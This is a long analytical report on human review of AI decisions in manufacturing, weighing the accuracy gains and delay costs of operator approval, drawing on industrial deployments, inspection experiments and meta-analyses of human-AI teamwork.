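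These products weaken the claim that moulding is too unpredictable for automatic adjustment, but the kind of adjustment they have made acceptable is narrow. activeMeltControl keeps the injected weight steady and doesn't estimate the risk of a defect, so it could hold the weight of damp plastic constant while moisture still left streaks on the surface. An operator might even take longer to notice the damp granules, because the weight would no longer vary.

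The published claims that activeMeltControl reduces scrap and increases uptime come from its maker and include no figures. *Can machine learning make it in medical?* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) reports that choosing settings automatically in a separate Sumitomo project made machine set-up 4.5 times faster and reduced start-up waste by 78%. Sumitomo calls the project a pre-study, and it involved a non-medical product. In the same article, Sumitomo's managers say they expect medical manufacturers to keep resisting automatic changes to validated processes.

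### The Borouge trial

The most ambitious recent claims come from Borouge, which makes polyethylene and polypropylene, the raw materials of many moulded parts. In June 2025, Borouge (2025) announced a trial with Honeywell that would create the petrochemical industry's "first AI-driven control room" at its plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In January 2026, Borouge reported that the companies had completed the trial in live production. That June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a product based on this work, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter.

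The announcements mix projections with observations:

| Reported figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Efficiency up to 20% higher | Potential gain that Borouge inferred from the trial |
| Downtime 20% lower | Potential gain that Borouge inferred from the trial |
| Operating costs up to 15% lower | Potential gain that Borouge inferred from the trial |
| Predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm | Observed in pilots of Honeywell's software |

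The last figure is a measurement, but it isn't evidence for automatic action. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* had already reported the same figure for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, where the software made the prediction and operators took the corrective action. The companies haven't announced how many changes the software made by itself at Ruwais, how many of those were right, or how often an operator stepped in.

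Honeywell and Borouge also describe the state of the project differently. Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", while Borouge planned more work to demonstrate the potential and assess whether to extend it. Borouge's wording more accurately reflects what the trial achieved.

Experion Cognition acts less independently than its advertising suggests. Control Global explains that a language model turns a plant's written procedures into step-by-step instructions, and experts at the plant verify each one before operators can use it. The software doesn't invent responses while the plant is running. In the example of automatic action, it makes only a modest change, replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value.

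Under this design, people still approve the response, but they do so weeks in advance and without a deadline, which is an advantage over asking an operator to judge a change in under a minute. The design works only for situations that someone has foreseen, which are also those where an operator's judgement adds least.

### The precedent of model-based control

Advocates of automatic adjustment often point to advanced process control, which refineries and chemical plants have used for decades. The software uses a mathematical model of how temperatures, flows and pressures affect one another to predict how the plant will behave over the next minutes or hours. It then changes several settings together to keep the plant near its most profitable operating point and within its limits.

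*Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, from IT/OT Insider, describes four phases in which companies came to let software adjust their processes. In the 1970s, engineers ran simulations that took hours and used the results as background information. From the mid-1980s, faster computers produced live recommendations, but operators overrode most of them at first. In the 1990s, companies let the software change settings within narrow bounds and discovered that the models drifted and needed constant maintenance. Since the 2000s, the software has run day and night on thousands of units, and operators can override it.

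TwinThread, an industrial AI vendor, sponsored the article, which simplifies the history. Shell was already using an early model-based controller in the 1970s, so not every plant followed the steps in this order. The article is still broadly right that engineers once doubted software could choose settings for a refinery, and that many refineries now rely on it to do so.

The article places most industrial AI in the first phase, but some suppliers are well past it. In *Closed-loop AI and process control*, Rohe reports that his employer, Imubit, has deployed more than 100 closed-loop AI controllers in industries such as refining, polymers and cement. Every minute, these controllers send new targets, within limits set by the plant's engineers, to either the control system or an existing model-based controller. When the targets go to an existing controller, that controller still keeps the plant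 within its constraints, so the AI takes over less than the phrase "closed-loop AI" suggests.

The closest match to a defect model is TwinThread's work at Hill's Pet Food, which IT/OT Insider also describes. The models predicted finished-product quality and at first recommended changes when a line started up. Hill's later moved to closed-loop operation and extended the system across the company. Cpk improved on several quality measures and material losses fell, even though operators' average tenure had halved. Supporters of automatic control would expect these results, but the article gives no figures and doesn't separate the benefit of the recommendations from that of closing the loop.

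There are two reasons to treat the precedent with care. First, engineers usually build a model-based controller by deliberately changing the settings and recording the response, while a defect model typically learns from whatever happened in past production. Second, operators' understanding still matters after decades of automatic control. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, the human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar recalls an operator dealing with a broken belt on a cooling fan. The operator knew the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the plant's feed, so the operator adjusted the model to prevent it and had the plant back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator on the same type of unit saw the feed drop and could only say that the controller had done it.

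Advice can come after automatic control as well as before it. At Dow, model-based controllers already adjust the process, and the company has tested an AI adviser on a couple of them to help people understand what the controllers are doing. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist there, calls the results mixed. He also says that an operator who sees something nobody can explain is obliged to turn it off.

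Some of the value also comes without letting models adjust the process. Albemarle, a chemical company, credits AI and analytics with savings of more than $150 million a year. Its manager for manufacturing AI describes thousands of models that predict equipment failures and quality problems rather than change settings.

### Evidence for each step

The staged route usually begins with shadow running and continues through advice and approval of each change to automatic action within limits. Its advocates talk about earning trust, but operators can come to trust a bad model and distrust a good one. Results are a better test. For the moulding line, the evidence might look like this:

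| Stage | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|
| Shadow running | Forecasts stay calibrated through several deliveries of granules and a mould change |
| Advice | A trial shows that following the recommendations reduces defects |
| Approval of each change | Harmful proposals are rare, and operators' rejections don't improve results |
| Action within limits | The same evidence again for any wider range |

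In a week of round-the-clock shadow running, the line makes about 800 defective parts, enough to estimate the share the model catches to within about three percentage points. But a week may include only one delivery of granules. The variety of conditions matters more than the number of parts, and a factory can't get that variety sooner by running the line faster.

Moving from advice to approval requires a different kind of evidence, because a model can forecast defects well and still recommend useless remedies. The factory could test the remedies by following the recommendation after a random half of the alerts and doing nothing after the other half. About a quarter of the alerts on this line are right. If the recommended action prevents half of those defects, a trial of roughly 300 alerts, or 20 hours of production, would probably detect the effect. If it prevents only a tenth, the trial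 would need more than 9,000 alerts and about 25 days. These are minimum figures, since alerts that come in runs provide less information than independent ones.

The gains from automatic changes must also cover the losses from rare bad ones. If changes cost nothing to make and prevent half of the correctly predicted defects, each change gains about 2.50 euros on average. A bad change that goes unnoticed for four hours costs about 5,400 euros, so the gains disappear if more than about one change in 2,200 is that bad. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the factory would need around 6,500 proposals in a row without such a mistake. If a camera revealed the problem within ten minutes, the loss would be 224 euros, and about 270 proposals would be enough. For many factories, faster inspection may therefore be a cheaper way to make automatic control viable than a better model.

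A clean record is evidence only about the conditions in which the factory collected it. Even after thousands of good proposals made with working sensors, engineers would know little about what the software would do with a broken one, so the limits on write access have to stay in place after the trial. The evidence also becomes less useful over time, because once the software prevents defects, engineers can no longer tell from the records what would have happened without it. They would need to switch the software off for short, randomly chosen periods and compare the results.

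The approval stage is the only one that tests both the model and the operator. If operators accept 98 of every 100 proposals, requiring their approval is worthwhile only if the two they reject would have done enough harm to justify delaying the other 98. To find out, the factory has to record the rejected proposals, try some of them under supervision, and set the resulting parts aside for inspection.

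## Do operators make the model's decisions more accurate?

An operator who reviews a model's decisions can correct its mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Review improves accuracy only if the operator makes more corrections than new mistakes.

### When review helps

Suppose each decision has two possible answers, such as passing or rejecting a part. The model is right with probability *a*. A person follows it with probability *f* when it is right and overrules it with probability *o* when it is wrong. After review, the share of correct decisions is

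a·f + (1 − a)·o

Without review the share is *a*, so review raises accuracy only when

(1 − a)·o > a·(1 − f)

The left side is the share of all decisions that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person spoils.

Suppose an operator overrules 80% of the model's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the operator corrects 8 decisions in every 100 and introduces 4.5 errors, which raises accuracy to 93.5%. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same operator corrects 0.8 decisions and introduces about 5 errors, which lowers accuracy to about 95%.

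When a model is very accurate, a reviewer therefore has few mistakes to correct and many correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn. The table's last column assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of the model's mistakes.

| Model's accuracy | Most that perfect review could add | Share of right decisions the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 percentage points | 1 in 5 |
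| 90% | 10 points | 1 in 11 |
| 95% | 5 points | 1 in 24 |
| 99% | 1 point | 1 in 124 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | About 1 in 1,250 |

The condition can also be written as

o / (1 − f) > a / (1 − a)

Operators make the model's decisions more accurate only if the rate at which they overrule wrong decisions, divided by the rate at which they overrule right ones, is greater than the odds that the model is right. If the model is 99% accurate, those odds are 99 to 1, so an operator must be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

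Operators can make the model's decisions more accurate only if they have some way of telling which ones are wrong, such as information that the model lacks. An operator who approves every decision adds delay without changing accuracy, and one who overrules at random lowers accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, measured how often factory workers follow and overrule a model. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2021 with every available worker on one shift at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to judge 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Workers could compare the images with a picture of a faultless board.

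Of the 56 people who took part, six did not finish in time and two approved every board. The main analysis excludes these eight, but including them did not change the conclusions. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' work experience and made 9,600 judgements in total.

The model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it did. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas where the model detected something unusual. The scores were the same for both groups.

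| Result | Model alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Good boards passed (calculated) | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| All boards judged correctly (calculated) | 97.5% | 93.3% | 98.6% |
| Followed the model when it was right | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the model when it was wrong | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
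| Typical time per board | – | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. The small difference in how long the workers took could easily be due to chance. A repeat of the experiment with untrained people recruited online found a gain of 6.3 points, so the effect probably doesn't depend much on experience.

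Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards passed, so the 28 defective boards count as much as the 172 good ones. A worker who passed every board would be right about 86% of them but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Whether review helps can be judged by plain accuracy, the share of all boards classified correctly. The model was right on 195 of the 200 boards (97.5%), missing two defective boards and rejecting three good ones. Workers who saw only the score corrected an average of 4.3 of these five mistakes but changed about 12.7 correct decisions to wrong ones, a net increase of about eight errors. Workers who saw the heatmap corrected 4.8 mistakes and introduced only 2.7, so their review reduced the total by about two.

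The workers with only the score were quite good at recognising the model's mistakes. They were 13 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one, but with this model they had to be more than 39 times as likely for their review to make the decisions more accurate. Workers with the heatmap were 69 times as likely. If these rates stayed the same for other models, review with only a score would improve on the decisions of a model that is right less than 93% of the time, and review with a heatmap would improve on those of one that is right less than 98.6% of the time. In practice, people would probably change how often they overrule a model as they learned how accurate it was.

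### Which mistakes the workers corrected

The workers with heatmaps found about the same share of defects as the model alone, 93.0% compared with 92.9%. They must have caught nearly all of the model's two misses but passed about two defective boards that the model had correctly flagged. Their advantage came from wrongly rejecting fewer good boards, fewer than one on average compared with the model's three.

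If good boards are expensive to scrap, saving two in every 200 may justify the 16 minutes or so that a worker spends judging them. If the main concern is defective boards reaching customers, the workers' review adds almost nothing to using the model alone. When workers saw only the score, they missed about five defective boards instead of two, and their review was worse at both saving good boards and catching defective ones.

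In a second experiment in the same paper, whether radiologists assisted by the model did better than the model alone depended on the measure. Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. The model alone judged 45 of the 50 images (90%) correctly, while radiologists who saw its score and a heatmap judged only about 79% correctly. But these radiologists found 90% of the lesions, compared with 71% for the model, and their balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 83.8% against 82.2%.

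The radiologists raised many more false alarms to miss fewer lesions, which may well be the right choice when a missed lesion could be cancer. A factory that makes aircraft parts might reason similarly. A factory can't judge whether operator review works until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Limits of the Siemens experiment

No group worked without the model, so the experiment can't show how accurate the workers were on their own. The comparison with the model alone is still valid, and it is the one that matters to a factory deciding whether to keep the reviewer.

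Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and one kind of explanation, and that defects were more common than workers usually see. People may look less carefully when defects are rare. Siemens funded one of the researchers, although the paper states that the funders had no control over the work.

The larger difficulty for a defect model is that the workers were inspecting finished boards, not adjusting a machine. A worker can compare a component highlighted in the heatmap with the reference picture in seconds, but an operator judging a forecast has no part to examine yet. The score-only group may be closer to this situation, but even they could look at the board.

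### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A heatmap can also mislead. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, each with 30 participants from a university pool. Participants had five seconds per picture to decide whether one of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould was faulty. Before each picture, a message gave a simulated model's verdict. In half of the trials with the model, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

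The researchers chose in advance which trials the model would get wrong. Its verdict was right in 80% of trials, but in 10% of trials it correctly reported a fault while the box marked an intact bar. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of them easy to see, and the second used only fractures, the hardest to see.

Over all trials, the boxes made people faster and more accurate. In the first experiment, they cut the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. In the second, they cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The model alone was wrong 20% of the time, so reviewers without boxes were more accurate than the model in the first experiment, where the faults were fairly easy to see, but less accurate in the second, where the faults were hard to see.

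In the second experiment, a correctly placed box cut the error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%, while a misplaced box raised it from 29.3% to 54.1%. The boxes had no clear effect on errors when the model missed a fault, gave a false alarm or correctly passed a mould.

Müller and colleagues tracked the participants' eyes to find out why. When the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Many apparently checked the marked bar, saw that it was intact and concluded that the model was wrong, when they would have done better to accept its prediction without looking.

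Even so, if the effects stayed the same size, the boxes would reduce errors on correctly flagged moulds overall as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. But people might start to ignore the boxes long before that many were misplaced.

Unlike the Siemens experiment, the first experiment also included trials without a model. Participants made about as many errors with the verdict alone as they did unaided, and fewer with the boxes. The verdict alone may have helped little because participants were probably already more accurate than the model.

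The participants were mostly students judging photographs, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, a far higher share than in most factories. The results are better evidence of how people respond to highlights than of how many errors a real inspection line would have.

### What the highlights changed

For every 100 decisions, the table shows how many reviewers corrected and how many they changed from right to wrong, calculated from the rates published in both papers.

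| Task | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights | Spoiled without highlights | Spoiled with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.8 | 5.1 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| Chocolate, six kinds of fault | 16.9 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Chocolate, fractures only | 14.7 | 14.2 | 18.8 | 6.8 |

In all four cases, highlights had little effect on the number of mistakes people corrected. They helped mainly by stopping people from rejecting correct decisions. This makes sense for inspection, because someone who can see the marked fault has a good reason to agree with the model. A highlight is less useful for finding a fault the model has missed, since it usually marks nothing there.

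Adding explanations may therefore not help operators catch more of the model's mistakes. The explanations could still be worthwhile if operators have been overruling the model too often.

### What explanations add on average

The Siemens result is unusually large compared with other research. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making decisions with AI that explained its output. Every task involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, as in inspection.

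To combine results from different tasks, Haag divided each difference between two groups by the standard deviation of people's results. People who had AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without AI. If results follow a normal distribution, the average person who had AI with explanations would do better than about 70% of people without AI.

People who had AI with explanations outperformed people who had AI without them by only 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of those without. Most of the benefit over working alone seems to come from the AI's answer, not the explanation. The heatmap's effect at Siemens was about 1.0 standard deviation, roughly 11 times Haag's average.

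Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Explanations that showed how much each input contributed, as SHAP does, had an average effect of 0.11, and those that showed what would have changed the model's answer had an average effect of −0.02, but the difference could be due to chance.

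A heatmap on a circuit board should do better than the average explanation because it points to something the worker can check immediately, while a list of influential measurements may give an operator no way of telling whether the forecast is right. But *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of such highlights, found that although they can improve performance, many studies show no effect or even harm. The Siemens experiment may also have overestimated the effect by chance, because it included only 48 workers from one plant.

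Haag did not compare the reviewed decisions with those of the AI alone, so the results can't show whether a factory with an accurate model should keep a human reviewer. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as in the chocolate experiments, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next.

### Better than the person or better than the model?

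Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the broadest comparison with AI alone in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond manufacturing, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues | Haag |
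|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.52, with explanations |
| Person with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | Not compared |
| AI with explanations against AI without | No significant difference | +0.09 |

People using AI did clearly better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. So a supplier can truthfully advertise that its model makes operators more accurate, even if the model would be even more accurate on its own.

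The average combines cases with opposite results. When people did better alone than the AI, the combination outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better alone, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. A factory is most likely to consider automatic control when its model outperforms its operators, so the 0.54 loss is more relevant.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which human involvement lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another, although the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging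 when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

These averages may not hold in a particular factory. Results varied enormously between experiments, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. Many participants had no professional experience of the task, while a moulding operator may have years of it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that experiments are published more often when they show people doing better with AI than alone, so the published experiments may exaggerate that benefit. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better performer.

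### Does feedback make review better?

Many of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session with 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

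Explanations combined with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 over the better performer, although the uncertainty range included a small loss. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31. A plausible reason is that people need to see many explanations alongside the right answers before they can tell which to trust.

The evidence for this is still limited. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked several of these differences and found the same direction of effect each time, but they agree that only new experiments can establish the cause.

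If they are right, the poorer feedback that operators get on forecasts is a further handicap. In inspection, a factory can recheck a sample of boards and show workers which of their decisions were wrong. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, and operators working with forecasts may wait four hours after a decision for the laboratory result.

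Operators could still learn from results grouped by type of warning. A trial that leaves the settings unchanged after some warnings, like the one for testing remedies, would also show how often each type was correct. An operator might learn, for example, that warnings based mainly on moisture are usually right, but those that follow a mould change are not.

### Reviewing only the uncertain decisions

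The condition for useful review also suggests that operators would help more if they reviewed only the decisions the model is likely to get wrong. If the Siemens model had been 97.5% accurate overall and 99.5% accurate on the 90% of boards where its confidence was highest, it would have been 79.5% accurate on the remaining 10%.

If workers who saw only the score reviewed just that uncertain tenth of the boards, and overruled the model at the same rates as in the experiment, they would raise overall accuracy from 97.5% to about 98.8%. Reviewing every board lowered accuracy to 93.3%.

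The real gain would probably be smaller, because boards that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for people. The approach also requires the model's confidence to be lower where it is wrong more often. A broken sensor could cause wrong decisions with high confidence, which nobody would review. Randomly checking some high-confidence decisions would partly guard against this.

Direct evidence for dividing up work in advance is scarce. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better performer, but it was far from statistically significant.

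### From judging parts to changing settings

In inspection, a part either passes or fails, so an operator who overrules a wrong decision always makes the right one. Machine settings involve more choices. If the model wrongly proposes a hotter barrel, an operator who rejects the proposal still has to decide whether to leave the temperature alone, lower it or check the dryer. If the operator's alternative is right only half the time, rejecting a bad proposal helps only half as much as it does in inspection. But several settings may produce equally good parts, so rejecting a good proposal may do little harm.

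Costs can matter even more than accuracy. Let *L* be the loss that the operator prevents by rejecting a bad change, and *G* the gain that the factory gives up when the operator rejects a good one. Leaving aside the cost of the operator's time and of any delay, review pays when

(1 − a)·o·L > a·(1 − f)·G

Operator review can save money even when it makes decisions less accurate. On the moulding line, a bad temperature change that goes unnoticed for four hours costs about 5,400 euros, while a typical good change gains about 2.50 euros. Suppose one proposed change in 10,000 is that bad, and the operator catches half of the bad changes but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Review then makes about five decisions in every 100 worse and very rarely improves one. But catching bad changes saves an average of 27 cents per proposal, while rejecting good ones loses about 13 cents.

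This is probably the best argument for keeping a reviewer on an accurate model. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. This argument also means that the accuracy figures above don't justify ruling out human approval for changes to a machine.

But the argument depends on operators catching mistakes they almost never see. In this example, review breaks even only if the operator stops at least 23% of the bad changes. With about 16 proposals an hour, a bad one would appear roughly once in four weeks of round-the-clock production, and several operators would share those shifts. The Siemens model was wrong on one board in 40 and the simulated chocolate model on one mould in five, so neither experiment shows whether people would notice a mistake that rare.

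## What does waiting for a person cost?

An operator who improves the model's decisions can still lose the factory money, because a drifting machine keeps making defective parts until someone approves the correction. The loss depends on how long the operator takes to approve it and how quickly the process gets worse.

### The parts of the delay

Before a recommendation takes effect, the operator has to notice it, judge whether it is right, decide what to do and change the setting. The table uses invented times to show how a ten-minute delay could arise on the moulding line.

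| Part of the delay | What the operator does | Time | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the alert | 4 minutes | Work on other machines, other alarms |
| Judging | Checks the dryer and the last few parts | 3 minutes | Evidence in another part of the hall |
| Deciding | Accepts the change, rejects it or chooses another | 1 minute | A rule that a supervisor must agree |
| Changing the setting | Goes to the control panel and enters the new value | 2 minutes | A confusing screen |

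After that, the barrel needs about four minutes to settle at its new temperature. It would take just as long if software changed the setting, so human review doesn't cause this delay.

Inspection experiments mostly measure how long people take to judge an item. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per circuit board, and participants in the chocolate-factory study took less than four seconds per picture, but they were already looking at the image. An operator who is clearing a jam on another machine might take several minutes to notice an alert. A pager might shorten that delay, but a better explanation on the screen would not.

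Operators also take longer to notice each alert when alerts pile up. If each of the moulding line's 15.6 alerts an hour needs two minutes of attention, one machine takes up 31 minutes of an operator's hour. Two machines would need 62 minutes, so the operator would fall further behind throughout the shift.

### Slow and fast processes

A ten-minute wait for the operator matters little if the process takes a whole shift to go wrong. Suppose the moulding line's defect rate drifts steadily from 2% to 20%, and the model warns the operator as the drift begins. The table shows the cost of a ten-minute wait at 20 euros per defect.

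| Time the defect rate takes to reach 20% | Extra defects during the wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 0.075 | 1.50 euros |
| One hour | 0.6 | 12 euros |
| Ten minutes | 3.6 | 72 euros |
| No time (a sudden jump) | 7.2 | 144 euros |

When the defect rate climbs steadily, doubling the wait quadruples the cost, because the process makes more defects in each successive minute. If an operator took an hour to respond to the eight-hour drift, the delay would cost the factory 54 euros.

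When a process drifts slowly, waiting for an operator's review is cheap only if the warning comes early. If the model doesn't warn the operator until the defect rate has reached 20%, a ten-minute wait costs at least 144 euros, even if the drift took all day. The same wait costs nothing if the warning comes ten minutes before the drift begins.

Waiting for an operator to review a change doesn't always cause a delay. If the control system allows only one barrel change every ten minutes, the operator can review the next proposal while the last change settles. Similarly, in a plant that makes its product in batches, a review causes no delay if it ends before the next batch starts.

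At the other extreme, a moulding machine fills the mould within seconds, so software that adjusts the filling while it is happening can't wait for a person's approval. Even a five-second review would take up a third of the line's 15-second cycle. People can't approve each correction, but they can set limits in advance and check the results afterwards, as they do with existing automatic systems.

### When review is worth the wait

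Between these extremes, the factory has to weigh the cost of waiting against the harm that the operator prevents. If the defect rate suddenly jumps from 2% to 20%, the 40 parts that the line makes during a ten-minute wait will include an average of 8 defective parts instead of 0.8. At 20 euros each, the 7.2 extra defects cost 144 euros, or 14.40 euros per minute of waiting.

Suppose that 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong because there was no drift, and that the operator catches 80% of those. Out of 100 recommendations, 90 are right, and waiting to carry them out costs 90 × 144, or 12,960 euros. The operator stops eight of the ten wrong changes, so review saves money only if those eight would have cost more than 12,960 euros in total, or an average of 1,620 euros each.

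In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the share of wrong ones that the operator stops, *D* the cost of delaying a right one, and *W* the average cost of a wrong automatic change. Leaving aside the cost of the operator's time, review pays when

w·o·W > (1 − w)·D

In the earlier example, the wrong temperature change costs about 5,400 euros if only a laboratory can detect it, and about 224 euros if a camera reveals it within ten minutes. By this test, a ten-minute review is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

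But *W* is an average, and many wrong changes may do little harm. If only one in five costs 5,400 euros and the others cost nothing, *W* is 1,080 euros and a ten-minute review costs more than it saves.

The accuracy of the recommendations matters even more. The next table gives the value of *W* above which review is worthwhile if the operator still catches 80% of the wrong recommendations.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | One-minute wait | Ten-minute wait |
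|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,782 euros | 17,820 euros |
| 10% | 162 euros | 1,620 euros |
| 75% | 6 euros | 60 euros |

Three-quarters of the moulding line's alerts about single parts were false alarms. If software changed a setting after every such alert, human review would be worthwhile even if each wrong change did only modest damage. When a model is right 99% of the time, waiting for review is justified only if the reviewer is very quick or the mistakes are very damaging.

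These figures assume that the operator accepts every good recommendation. Suppose that when the operator rejects one, the drift continues until the laboratory finds it after four hours. Each rejection then leads to about 173 extra defects and costs 3,456 euros. Rejecting 5% of good recommendations raises the break-even cost of a wrong change from 1,620 to about 3,480 euros. Rejecting 10% raises it to about 5,350 euros, which leaves almost no net benefit from preventing a 5,400-euro mistake.

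Repeating the recommendation would avoid most of this loss. If the operator rejects 5% of good recommendations at first but accepts them ten minutes later, the break-even cost is only about 1,700 euros. But repetition also gives the operator a second chance to accept a wrong recommendation.

A factory can also shorten the wait without giving up review. Suppose the software makes the change after two minutes unless the operator stops it, and the operator catches only 40% of wrong changes in that time. This pays off when a wrong change costs more than about 650 euros, and it does better than the full ten-minute review until that cost reaches about 2,600 euros. Above that, catching more mistakes is worth the longer wait.

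The factory could also stop the machine while the operator investigates. This prevents the extra defects but loses 40 parts of production. Leaving aside any waste when the machine restarts, stopping is cheaper than continuing if the factory normally earns less than 3.60 euros per part.

### Response times in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Italy and Ireland tested how AI advice affects response times in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23:

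| Group | Instructions for dealing with faults | Alarms ranked by priority | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On paper | No | No |
| 2 | On paper | Yes | No |
| 3 | On screen | Yes | No |
| 4 | On screen | Yes | Yes |

The AI system detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened list of steps that changed with the state of the plant. Participants still had to carry out the steps themselves.

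Each participant faced three faults, in tests of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and control the pump while the backup started. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor under control until the end of the 18-minute test, by which time a field operator would supposedly have fixed the fault.

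Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the results of 87 participants. The effect of the AI advice appears in the comparison between groups 3 and 4:

| Result with AI advice | Tank pressure | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time to make the main adjustment | No clear difference | Shorter | Not comparable |
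| Time until the alarm cleared | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Share of participants who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

This is good evidence that advice can speed up people's responses to fairly simple faults. The researchers report the statistical significance of the differences but not average times in seconds, so manufacturers can't use the results to estimate how much time the advice would save.

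The results for the reactor fault are less encouraging. "Response time" here means how long the participant kept the temperature from spiking, so a longer time is better. The AI group's times appear to have been shorter, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. The estimates were 31% for the AI group and 36% for the group with only on-screen instructions in one model, and 45% and 43% in the other. These estimates are too close, and depend too much on the choice of model, to show whether the advice helped.

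Ranking the alarms may have helped more. In the reactor test, group 2 failed less often than group 1 (p = 0.034). But this was one of about 30 statistical comparisons between the two groups, and chance alone would typically produce one or two results that strong.

The time to first action also added nothing useful when Amazu and colleagues tried to predict which participants would fail. The number of alarms was one of the strongest predictors, perhaps partly because participants who handle a fault badly set off more alarms.

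### Workload and awareness

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, also compared people who had on-screen instructions with people who had both the instructions and AI advice. They report 47 participants, although their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. They used the same simulator and faults as the larger study, and probably many of the same participants, so their results don't independently confirm its findings.

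On average, the AI group responded faster, set the controls closer to the recommended values and rated its workload lower, but the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. During the alarm flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. For such situations, Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software take full control or having the operator handle the fault manually, but they didn't test either option in their experiment.

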